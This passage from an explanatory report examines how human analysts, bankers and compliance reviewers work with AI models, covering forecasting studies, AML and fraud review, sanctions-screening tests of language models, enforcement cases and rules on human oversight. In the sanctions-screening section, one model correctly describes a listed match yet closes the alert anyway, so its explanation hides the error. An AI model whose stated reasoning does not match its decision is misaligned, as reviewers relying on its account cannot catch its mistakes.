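Other research links AI to better forecasts. In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo studied investment banks' spending on AI and interviewed analysts about how they work. Analysts at banks that invested more in AI updated their forecasts sooner after companies filed annual reports, especially once regulators required filings in a more machine-readable format. Their forecasts were also better and bolder, particularly where private information was more important and easier for analysts to obtain. These analysts also took part in more earnings calls.

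These analysts made better forecasts in the cases where private information matters most, which suggests that they had learned something that justified departing from the consensus. Boldness alone would not be evidence of this, since a bold forecast can be wrong. Shanthikumar and Yoo argue that AI took over some of the work of reading public documents and that analysts used the time to gather private information.

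*AI-powered Analysts* also found that analysts at brokerages that used more AI made more accurate forecasts. The gain was larger for analysts with less experience covering the company. Part of the gain came because decision fatigue, the tendency to decide less well after many decisions in a row, affected forecasts less. This seems to contradict the finding that a new AI tool hurt the busiest analysts most.

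Both findings can be true if some AI tools save attention and others use it up. Suppose an analyst covers 20 companies. A tool that summarises their filings saves her 30 minutes per company, which frees ten hours for calling suppliers. Another tool finds five extra sources per company, and each takes six minutes to check, so she needs ten more hours. If she doesn't have that time, she must publish forecasts based on evidence she hasn't properly compared. A colleague who covers five companies needs only two and a half extra hours and may benefit from the same sources.

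Xue and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why Italian analysts' forecasts got worse when Italy banned ChatGPT. Analysts had used ChatGPT mainly for routine tasks such as summarising, so those tasks took longer without it. Mercury gave analysts more to read.

How analysts use the time they save also matters. Shanthikumar and Yoo found that AI investment was also associated with analysts covering new companies and industries. If a bank uses all the saved time for added coverage, its analysts could face the kind of workload at which Xue and colleagues found that accuracy fell.

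This doesn't prove that spending on AI caused the better forecasts, because banks that can afford AI can also afford better analysts and data. Shanthikumar and Yoo also studied the launch of an AI research assistant at Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, and found consistent results. The timing of a launch is better evidence than a comparison between richer and poorer banks, but this evidence comes from a single bank.

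The shift towards private information appears to have begun before generative AI. Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that analysts whose companies were more exposed to "big data" put more effort into work that relies on soft skills, which helped improve the average forecast. Some of these analysts dropped the exposed companies or left the profession, and a disproportionate number of those who left were highly accurate. A firm that wants human judgment where models are weak may therefore find it harder to keep the people who have it.

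### Bankers with the final say on loans

The studies of analysts rarely show what a person did with a particular model output, but an experiment at a large German savings bank does. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 experienced bankers to advise customers on whether to invest in personal loans. Each banker assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's rating of the borrower's default risk. The bankers earned ten euros for each correct recommendation in a random sample of their answers.

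The bankers' final recommendation differed from the AI's in 30% of the 270 assessments. They had seen its risk rating but not its recommendation, so they may not have realised how often they were overriding it. Their views moved closer to the AI's after they saw the rating, so they did take it into account.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not lower the quality of the advice. The bankers' recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 27 bankers, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about eight percentage points to a gain of about two. Each recommendation is either to invest or not, so every change either corrects an error or creates one. If the bankers changed 30% of recommendations and lost three points of accuracy, about 45% of their changes were right.

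The bankers had little chance to do better than this, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. A loan officer who has met the borrower and visited the business has private information that the experiment left out. Experience alone didn't help these bankers weigh the same facts better, but the experiment didn't test how well they would use private information.

The second part of the experiment tested how customers responded to advice. Customers first decided how much to invest in ten loans, then received advice and decided again. The researchers told some customers, chosen at random, that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the banker's advice without learning that an AI had been involved.

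Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially on riskier loans, even though the AI's and the bankers' recommendations were each right for seven of the ten loans. Customers also followed a banker who had used an AI about as closely as one who appeared to have worked alone, so they don't seem to have thought the combination was more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason people followed advice more closely when a banker was involved.

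Customers who followed the advice more closely were better off because the advice was mostly good. In that sense, the bankers were useful to the bank and its customers. But the benefit didn't come from the bankers' judgment, and a banker who approved every AI recommendation without reading it might have reassured customers just as much. The same trust would make bad advice more harmful.

### Overriding an investment strategy

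Fund managers make similar decisions when a computer strategy picks a share they dislike. In the 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues tested a portfolio that bought shares when their model was more optimistic than the median analyst and bet against shares when it was more pessimistic. The portfolio earned at least 0.75% a month more than its exposure to common sources of risk would explain.

The reliable part of that return came from shares on which the model was more optimistic than the analysts. A fund manager is tempted to overrule a strategy's decision to buy such shares, because the people who follow the companies most closely are unenthusiastic. In these data, siding with the analysts would have reduced returns on average. When analysts were more optimistic than the model, the disagreement was less informative, perhaps because analysts are so often optimistic.

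In the draft, analysts and the model were most likely to be far apart when one of them had a clear advantage. Because either could have it, a very large disagreement isn't evidence for either side. The model tended to have the advantage when a company had published a great deal, and analysts did when the company had many intangible assets.

A fund manager can also damage a strategy with overrides that are usually right. Suppose the strategy picks 30 shares. Three of them double in value over the year and the other 27 each gain 5%, so the portfolio returns 14.5%. The manager removes the ten companies with the most worrying news. Eight of the ten do worse than the portfolio's average, so he appears to be right 80% of the time. But the other two were among the three that doubled, and the remaining 20 shares return only 9.75%.

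Worrying news often makes a company's shares cheap, so a strategy of buying cheap shares will tend to pick companies that make managers uncomfortable. That discomfort is a poor reason to override the strategy, because the price already reflects the news. Managers have a better reason if they know something missing from both the price and the strategy's data.

### Why a language model's record is hard to judge

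An analyst can decide how much weight to give a model only if she knows how accurate it is. She can test an ordinary statistical model on past years that its builders held back from its training. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of text up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. If she asks it to forecast a company's 2021 earnings, that text may already include what the company earned.

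A model tested on past events may have been trained on data that reveals what happened next. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and it can be subtle. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* that an old announcement may contain hints that only make sense to someone who knows what came next. A model may also have learned methods of analysis that nobody used at the time. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test.

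Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of 30 April 2023, to forecast earnings one year ahead from 7,114 company announcements made in the year before the cutoff and the year after it. The forecasts were less accurate after the cutoff, but the model's stated confidence did not systematically fall. An analyst who had learned to trust its confident forecasts on older announcements would have had no warning that its confident forecasts on newer ones were less reliable.

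A test that overstates a model's accuracy can lead an analyst to rely on the model too much, even if she does her calculations correctly. Suppose her forecasts have a typical error of 12%, the model's have a typical error of 8% in tests on past years, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3. The formula for combining forecasts gives her own forecast a weight of about 23%. But if the model's typical error on new announcements is 15%, her forecast's weight should be about 66%. With the 23% weight, the combined forecast has a typical error of 12.6%, which is worse than the 12% she would get by ignoring the model. The correct weight would have reduced the error to 10.6%.

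The same study found a better warning sign than the model's confidence, which was whether it focused on different financial measures from analysts. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the three measures that mattered most for each forecast. When its choices were one standard deviation closer to the measures analysts emphasise, its forecast error was 16.8% lower. Its accuracy approached the analysts' own when the choices were close, and otherwise fell clearly short.

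An analyst could use this as a check, but only if she already knows which measures matter for the company. A model that uses the same figures as she does will tend to make the same mistakes, so it may be most accurate in the cases where it adds least to what she already knows.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model answers "buy" in 60% of runs and "hold" in the rest. Two analysts who each ask once will get different recommendations 48% of the time. Asking five times and taking the majority answer gives "buy" in only 68% of attempts, so repetition mainly shows how uncertain the recommendation is.

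An analyst can also rerun the model until it gives the answer she wants. If she prefers "hold" and asks up to three times, she has a 78% chance of getting it at least once. Her file will then show that she and the model agreed, although she overrode it. A later reviewer can detect this only if the firm keeps every run.

A model's recommendation also depends on the documents it is given. An analyst who pastes in a summary of an annual report may get a different recommendation than a colleague who uses the full text, because the summary left out a warning about a loan due next year. A track record therefore applies to a whole procedure, including the model version, the wording of the question and the documents supplied. If any of these changes, the old record becomes a weaker guide to future results.

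The cleanest test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a June 2026 paper by Koijen and Levy that tests language models this way, in real time, on share returns around earnings announcements. Such tests matter most for the newest models because there are few or no outcomes after their training cutoffs to test them on. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and is far less capable than current models, so its errors are a poor guide to theirs. But any model trained on past text can have the same look-ahead bias.

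A firm can learn how accurate a model is much faster than it can learn whether an analyst improves on it. Thousands of listed companies report earnings each quarter, so a firm that records the model's forecasts for all of them will have a large sample of live forecasts within months, though an economic surprise may push many of the errors in the same direction. An analyst who covers 15 of those companies could need decades to prove a small advantage over the model.

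### When many investors use similar models

An analyst can add value by making her own firm's forecast more accurate. She can also add value through the consensus, the average of many analysts' forecasts, which investors also rely on. An independent forecast can improve the consensus more than it benefits the analyst who makes it.

Suppose ten analysts cover a company. Each has a typical error of 15%, and the correlation between any two analysts' errors is 0.3. When each analyst's errors have a standard deviation of s, the correlation between them is r and there are n analysts, the typical error of their average is:

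s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

This gives 9.1%, because the analysts' individual mistakes partly cancel out. Now suppose they can all use a model whose typical error is 10% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each analyst's.

| What the ten analysts publish | Typical error of each forecast | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Their own forecasts | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| An equal mix of their own and the model's | 10.2% | 8.3% |
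| The model's forecast | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If all ten analysts adopt the model's forecast, each becomes much more accurate, but the consensus gets worse because their separate errors no longer cancel out. An equal mix of each analyst's own forecast and the model's gives a better consensus than either alone. Yet each analyst who publishes the mix is slightly less accurate than the model, so judged only on her own accuracy, she is giving her judgment too much weight.

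Investors' profits also depend on independent judgment. Suppose so many investors use the same model that the share price, about $79, already reflects its forecast of $4.40. If the analyst's $5 forecast deserves a weight of 23%, the share is worth about $82. She makes the forecast only slightly more accurate, but her fund can't profit from the model's forecast because the price already includes it. The 3% difference between $79 and $82 comes entirely from what she knows.

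Views have shown some signs of converging. In the 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues found that the gap between analysts' forecasts and their model's narrowed over time, possibly because analysts were using data and AI tools more. Grennan and Michaely found that competition from outside AI tools made analysts' research less novel and reduced their pay. The weaker trading response to reports that cited FactSet after Mercury's launch could have a similar cause, although Xue and colleagues think investors found the mixed evidence hard to process.

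Analysts had not become redundant by the end of the older data, even though their forecasts had moved closer to the model's. The combined forecast in the draft beat the model alone in 16 of 18 years, and by a growing margin. Analysts who agree with a model more often can still add value where they disagree, provided the disagreement reflects something they found out for themselves.

Firms may unintentionally discourage this. In the table, the analysts who publish the model's forecast have the lowest individual error, at 10.0% against 10.2% for those who mix in their own views. A brokerage that pays its analysts for individual accuracy would reward them for copying the model, and clients who average their forecasts would get a typical error of 10% instead of 8.3%.

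## Where reviewers add to models in compliance work

Banks seldom learn whether they were right to close an alert, so there is much less evidence about where compliance reviewers improve on a model than about where investment analysts do. The most careful experiments are on card fraud, where cardholders soon dispute payments they didn't make. Researchers have measured little in anti-money-laundering work.

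### From alert to report

An example in *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) starts with an alert for a $9,500 payment, just under a $10,000 threshold. The first review checks for other warning signs, such as round sums, customers with political connections and links to risky countries. The case also involves a senator and money from an account in the Bahamas, and a level 2 analyst passes it to level 3. If investigators still find no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with a narrative of what happened and why it looks like a crime.

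Models can now take part at every step. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OCBC, a bank in Singapore, looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Before any analyst sees the cases, a statistical model made up of many small decision trees scores 20,000 to 30,000 of them a week, using about 280 facts about each customer's payments, history and connections. A second program calculates how much each fact raised or lowered the score. A language model then turns the ten most influential facts into a short explanation, which the analyst reads alongside the score before deciding whether the customer is a mule.

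OCBC's analysts can investigate only about 100 of these cases a week, so the bank decides more than 99% of them on the model's score alone. It sends analysts only customers who score above 0.8. If the scores are well calibrated, a customer with a 70% chance of being a mule never reaches this queue. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 because it best balanced finding mules against avoiding false alarms, on a measure that ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. But with so few analysts, a lower threshold might only have produced alerts that nobody had time to read.

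Other systems act later in the process. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose a system in which a language model reads the alert, the customer's details and the bank's guidance, then recommends what to do. The model has to cite its evidence and list any that is missing or counts against its recommendation. The system also alters a few facts to check that the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a tool that drafts the narrative for a suspicious activity report.

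Some systems settle most cases without human review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studies an online retailer whose fraud model automatically approves 82% of card payments and rejects 3%. Most of the rest go to human analysts.

Reviewers may not see checking the model as their job. At one bank described in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), the analysts who monitor transactions generally leave the quality of the model's output to a separate quality assurance team.

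### A queue of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are truly suspicious. A model recommends escalating 2,000 and closing the other 8,000, including 20 of the suspicious ones. The table compares three reviewers who work through those 8,000.

| What the reviewer does | Suspicious alerts caught | Needless escalations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model every time | 0 | 0 | 99.75% |
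| Escalates 170 alerts at random | About 0.4 | About 170 | 97.6% |
| Catches half the suspicious alerts and wrongly escalates 2% of the rest | 10 | About 160 | 97.9% |

A manager who looked only at accuracy would prefer the first reviewer, who may not have opened any files. Counting how often reviewers agree with the model wouldn't help either, because the second and third both agree with it on about 98% of alerts, although one picks at random and the other finds half the crimes the model missed.

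The third reviewer's overrides catch ten suspicious alerts but add about 160 needless escalations, so only about one in 17 of her escalations is justified. She still adds value if a miss does more harm than about 16 needless escalations. If a miss does as much harm as 50, the net benefit of her overrides equals avoiding 340 needless escalations.

Counting her reading time makes her review harder to justify. At four minutes an alert, she spends about 533 hours on the 8,000 alerts. If a needless investigation takes two hours, that is as long as 267 of them, and a miss now has to be about 43 times as bad as a needless investigation for her work to be worthwhile. At 50 to 1 it still is, but the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding only about 73 needless investigations. A bank that could tell her which 2,000 alerts to read would get much more benefit from each hour of her time, provided most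 of the suspicious ones were among them.

Accuracy is misleading for the other 2,000 alerts too. Only 180 of them are suspicious, so a reviewer who agrees with every recommendation to escalate is right 9% of the time. She could raise that to 91% by closing them all, but she would miss all 180 suspicious ones. A reviewer who closed all 10,000 alerts would be right 98% of the time and would also miss every suspicious one.

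She can still save the bank a lot of work if she is careful. If she closes half of the 1,820 innocent alerts, she saves 910 investigations. When one missed suspicious alert counts as much as 50 investigations, she can wrongly close up to 18 before the losses outweigh the savings. She therefore has to recognise at least 90% of the suspicious alerts, but she won't find out if she falls short because nobody investigates the alerts she closes.

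### Information the model lacks

A reviewer who catches ten of the 20 must be using something that the model isn't, often the reason for a payment. Suppose $40,000 arrives in a customer's account and leaves the same afternoon. OCBC's model compares how much money comes in and goes out over periods of 7 to 180 days, so a sudden movement like this could raise the score. The reviewer can ask for a letter from the customer's solicitor, which may show that the money was a deposit on a house, and she can check that the solicitor exists.

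Documents can also make an ordinary payment look suspicious. A transfer of $12,000 to a furniture supplier is unremarkable until the reviewer opens the invoice and sees that the supplier was founded last week. A language model could notice this too if it had the invoice.

New laundering methods are the best case for human judgment, because a model learns from crimes that somebody has already recognised. OCBC's training data began with 2,176 records, including 1,680 of mules identified by the police or the bank's own analysts. The bank then added customers from the general population as examples of innocent behaviour, so any undetected mules among them would have trained the model to treat their behaviour as normal. A reviewer who hears about a new method from the police can look for it the same day, whereas the model must first be retrained on confirmed cases.

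But much of what a reviewer notices will already be in the score. OCBC's model uses the age of the account, the number of police orders the customer has received and payments to people whom the bank has reported before. An analyst who escalates because of one of those facts is repeating the model's evidence. The written explanation isn't a second opinion either, because the bank instructs the language model to cite only the ten facts it receives from the scoring system. It may help her understand the score, but she has to look elsewhere in the file to improve on the score.

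OCBC's results show how hard it is to tell whether a model is finding more money mules or analysts are agreeing with it more readily. Under the old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 monthly alerts as mules, or about 129. With the new system, they confirmed 89% of 302, or about 269. The model may well be finding many more mules, and the police independently identified some of those in its training data. But analysts see the model's score and explanation before they confirm an alert, so some of the rise could come from a greater readiness to agree. Their decisions are also added to the training data, so if an analyst wrongly confirms an alert because the explanation was convincing, the next version of the model will be trained on her mistake.

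### Experiments with fraud analysts

The online retailer's fraud analysts have taken part in two experiments. The retailer's model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000, and the analysts mainly review payments scored between 500 and 617, where the model is least certain. Both experiments used real past payments, so the researchers knew which were fraudulent.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three analysts a set of payments, half of which were fraudulent. With only the payment details, the analysts were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, they decided in 45 seconds instead of 60, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding an explanation of the score raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, though the increase could have been due to chance.

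The fall in accuracy is only weak evidence of over-reliance. The analysts reviewed just 200 payments in each of the first two stages, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. When they could see the score, they also agreed with one another on only 63% of a small set of shared payments, compared with 77% before. If they had simply been copying the score, they should have agreed more often.

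Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts, 500 payments per stage and the true fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could also send doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

| Result | Payment details only | With the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Honest payments wrongly rejected | 18.7% | 12.0% |
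| Payments sent to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Revenue lost through mistakes | 9.5% | 8.9% |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate, almost entirely because they rejected fewer honest customers. The analysts still missed half the frauds. A missed fraud cost the retailer much more than a wrongly rejected customer, so the gain in revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model detected the same signals as the analysts, which would explain why it helped them work faster but not find more fraud.

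The analysts may have read the payments only slightly faster. The researchers counted ten extra minutes for every payment that went to a senior analyst, so the drop in those referrals would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The main difference was that the analysts were more confident, saying they were certain of 24% of their decisions instead of 12%.

Explanations of the score increased the analysts' confidence again, in one version to 36%, but didn't improve their decisions. They also slowed the analysts down by 6 to 16 seconds per payment. The researchers also tried fake explanations that highlighted irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts recognised these as poor and felt less confident, but their results were about the same as with the real explanations.

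Neither experiment tested the model alone, but a rough comparison is possible. If the retailer had approved every payment in the middle band, it would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. But it would have lost about 13% of its possible revenue, based on the researchers' cost figures and assuming that fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size. The analysts who saw the score lost 9%, so they saved at most about four percentage points of that revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because the model could have rejected the highest-scoring payments in the band by itself.

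Both studies involved the same three people, who saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations. They could have improved with practice or become tired. The score made analysts more accurate in one study and less accurate in the other, most likely because the first study used an artificial fraud rate. Analysts used to seeing mostly legitimate payments will approve too many when half are fraudulent. The second study is therefore the better guide to ordinary work, but it can't show how reviewers would cope with a sudden rise in fraud.

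### Language models in alert review

It is hard to find a published trial that compares compliance reviewers' decisions on alerts with and without a language model's recommendation. In *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (2025), Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues also found few studies of how anti-money-laundering staff interact with AI or recover their trust in it after an error.

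The closest thing to a trial is a master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025). It tested 52 anti-money-laundering employees of a Georgian bank on four tasks, such as summarising a contract in Slovak and searching for bad news about a company. Each employee did two of the tasks with a language model and two without. With the model, tasks took an average of 13.8 minutes instead of 28.5, and accuracy was 83.9% instead of 78.3%.

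This is weak evidence about alert review. None of the tasks involved deciding an alert, and two depended on reading a foreign language, where a language model has an obvious advantage. The abstract also contradicts the rest of the thesis by describing five tasks and two separate groups, one with AI and one without. Bagashvili didn't measure how often employees accepted a wrong answer from the model. Checking may have mattered, since people who spent longer on a task with the model tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44). Without the model, the link was weaker and could have been chance. But the tasks varied in difficulty, so the extra time may not have been spent checking.

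More is known about how language models perform on alerts by themselves. For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) invented 12,200 bank customers, of whom 1,200 were people on the British or European Union sanctions lists with their names or birth dates slightly altered. A search program flagged matching names, and three language models decided which alerts to close under a written policy. The policy allowed closure only if the birth dates clearly conflicted or the names were truly different. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that closed an alert only when the dates conflicted.

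All three models reduced the work for human investigators. The rule escalated 298 of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, while the best model, Google's Gemma, escalated seven. The models did better because they could distinguish between similar but different surnames, which the rule could not.

The models also closed alerts on people who were on the list. At first they appeared to pass a safety test Huyut had set in advance, which allowed them to miss at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. He then discovered that his program had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule had correctly closed their alerts. With those customers removed, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%, so none of them could pass.

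Each model made a different kind of mistake. DeepSeek's model treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Gemma often mistook a reordered or mistyped name for a different one. A reviewer could catch either mistake by comparing the customer with the list entry directly. The third model, Alibaba's Qwen, missed 24 people. In 17 of those cases it correctly described the match but closed the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

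Whether a bank should accept such mistakes depends on how rare true matches are. In the test, about 40% of customers with alerts were on the list. Gemma avoided 291 needless escalations but missed 17 people, so using it would be worse than using the rule if one miss did more harm than about 17 needless escalations. If a bank had 100,000 customers with alerts and only 100 were true matches, Gemma would avoid about 17,600 needless escalations at the same error rates and miss one or two people. A miss would then have to do as much harm as 11,000 needless escalations to cancel the benefit. However, the error rates for real customers could be quite different, and letting even one listed person through breaches sanctions law.

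The name search accounted for most of the missed people. It failed to find 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while the language models wrongly closed alerts on 17 to 24 of those it did find. The search did worst on Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, and found only 69% of them. A reviewer who reads Arabic would recognise such names easily, but she only sees the alerts that the search produces.

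### When the system never raises the alert

Two British enforcement cases show what happens when a bank relies on a faulty monitoring system. In September 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank £28,959,426 (*Final Notice*, 2024). Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to the notice, the bank found in January 2023 that its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017.

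The cause was a wrong setting that made the system compare customers only with listed people who were British citizens or residents, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*, a law firm's summary of the case. Of the 3,088 people on the list, 39, or about 1%, met that condition.

Starling's system raised no alert, so the reviewers had no wrong recommendation to defer to or override, however good their judgment was or however much they trusted it. The people responsible for the system had failed to check its coverage, and training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have fixed that.

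Someone with no knowledge of the settings could still have suspected a problem, because the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023. Name searches normally produce many false matches. With 3.6 million customers, even one false match for every 100,000 would have meant 36 alerts. King & Spalding's *FCA Fines Starling Bank Over Financial Sanctions Screening Failures* lists poor testing of the screening system and a lack of information about the number of alerts among the bank's weaknesses. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, quotes the regulator on a "capability gap" among the bank's leaders in understanding what sanctions rules required.

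At NatWest, the monitoring system raised alerts, but some of its data were wrong. The bank's customer Fowler Oldfield, a jewellery business in Bradford, paid in £365 million, including £264 million in cash. The Independent reports that between 2008 and March 2017, when cash was paid directly into accounts, the system recorded it as cheques. This affected about £165 million of the company's deposits. Cash is a much stronger warning sign than a cheque, because a cheque can be traced to the account that paid it.

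In 2021 NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences of failing to comply with money-laundering regulations, and the court fined it £264.8 million. These were the first criminal charges the FCA had brought over such failings. The offences took place between November 2012 and June 2016, according to the judge in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021). In its statement of facts for the case, NatWest accepted that its monitoring of the account involved had not reflected the risk.

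A reviewer who closed an alert because her screen showed "cheque" would have deferred to bad data, and she could have caught the mistake by looking at the paying-in records. But the system's error can't explain the whole failure. Fowler Oldfield was the subject of ten automated alerts and also 11 internal reports of suspected money laundering, none of which led the bank to file a suspicious activity report on it.

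Some employees also had information that no monitoring system held. The London Economic reports that staff at a cash centre worried about the company's Scottish banknotes, which smelled musty, as if someone had kept them under floorboards. The departing manager of another cash centre called the company's activity the most suspicious he had ever seen. He was overruled by a less well-informed financial crime manager, who thought there were "macroeconomic reasons" for the rise in cash.

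The bank could have tested the manager's explanation with a figure it already had. When it took on Fowler Oldfield, it expected the company to turn over £15 million a year. At that rate, the company would have needed 24 years to pay in £365 million.

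## What rules on human review require and what they achieve

NatWest employees looked at Fowler Oldfield's account many times, so a rule requiring human review would not by itself have stopped the money laundering. Rules on review can require a firm to put a person in the process, to give that person the means to disagree with the model, or to show that the person's review improves decisions.

Most current rules on human review go no further than requiring that the reviewer be able to disagree with the model, and many of them are not binding. A bank that gives its reviewer four minutes per alert already has a person in the process. If she also has the customer's file, time to read it and authority to overrule the model, she can disagree. Even then, the bank could make worse decisions than the model would alone.

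### Effective challenge in American banking

A 2011 guidance letter known as SR 11-7 was the main American text on bank models for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced both that letter and their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

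The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A junior analyst who finds a flaw does not provide effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore the finding.

Effective challenge concerns the model as a whole, as when an expert shows that a monitoring system records cash as cheques. A reviewer who reopens one alert is only disagreeing with an output. The regulators also say that sound validation includes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. That comparison shows how well the model performs, but not whether people improve its decisions when they overrule it.

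SR 11-7 came closer to addressing that question by advising banks to track overrides and analyse how they turned out. It treated overrides that consistently improved results as a sign that the model needed revision. The monitoring section of the 2026 guidance contains no such advice.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which together make up much of the technology that reviewers use. A compliance department that raises alerts with fixed rules and drafts its reports with a language model might therefore use nothing the guidance covers. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

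On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners reviewing generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework covers human approval for consequential decisions and records that would let a bank reconstruct what an AI system did, according to The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. But it creates no new requirements, and the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

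American anti-money-laundering law requires banks to appoint a compliance officer and have their programmes independently tested, but it doesn't require a person to decide every alert.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 26, the organisations using the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these articles require that a person be able to disagree with an output, but neither requires a firm to show that such disagreements help.

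The Act classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Its high-risk list doesn't include earnings forecasts, company credit ratings or money-laundering alerts, so most of the work of investment analysts and compliance reviewers falls outside Article 14. The article doesn't yet bind lenders either, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

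Staying aware of automation bias is also a modest aim. Kupfer and colleagues found that warnings can make people check more thoroughly, but a reviewer who knows that people over-rely on models may still not know which alerts the model got wrong.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having a loan officer who almost always follows the score.

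New EU anti-money-laundering rules, which apply from 10 July 2027, allow banks to use AI but require "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks one. The listed decisions do not include closing an individual alert. The intervention must ensure that decisions are accurate and appropriate, which is the nearest European law comes to linking review with better decisions, but the rules set no test of whether it achieved anything.

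### Principles in Britain and Singapore, and standards for analysts

Britain's FCA relies on existing rules for AI. The law firm BCLP (2025) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, reaffirmed in December 2025 that it would not write AI-specific rules because the technology changes every three to six months. The FCA has indicated that it will publish examples of good and bad practice around the end of 2026, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard.

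An FCA review led by Sheldon Mills and published in July 2026 treats the human's role as something a firm should choose deliberately. According to a summary by ezbob, which sells lending software, the review's "autonomy spectrum" runs from a person who operates the system to one who only observes it. In the review's example of lending to small businesses, AI recommends decisions and underwriters guide the unusual cases. The firm remains responsible for the results whichever role it chooses for the person.

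On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Human oversight is among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms have until October 2027 to meet some of the expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that AI used for credit decisions will need stricter controls than AI used to proofread emails.

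In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, applies its ordinary rules to AI. Its 2026 oversight report lists human review of model outputs as a practice firms could consider, and warns about AI agents that act without human approval. Rule 2241 matters more for equity research because it requires firms to have policies ensuring that every recommendation and price target has a reasonable basis.

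The CFA Institute, which sets professional standards for investment analysts, similarly requires its members to have a "reasonable and adequate basis", supported by appropriate research, for any recommendation. An analyst who uses a model needs to understand its assumptions and limits but doesn't have to be an expert in how it works.

An analyst can have a reasonable basis for either deferring to a model or overriding it. The analyst who expects earnings of $5 could publish the model's $4.40 if she understands the model and has good evidence of its record. She could also publish $5 based on her supplier's new order. Under the standard, she can't copy a number she can't explain, but she can publish a carefully researched forecast that is less accurate than the model's.

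### What happened with credit ratings

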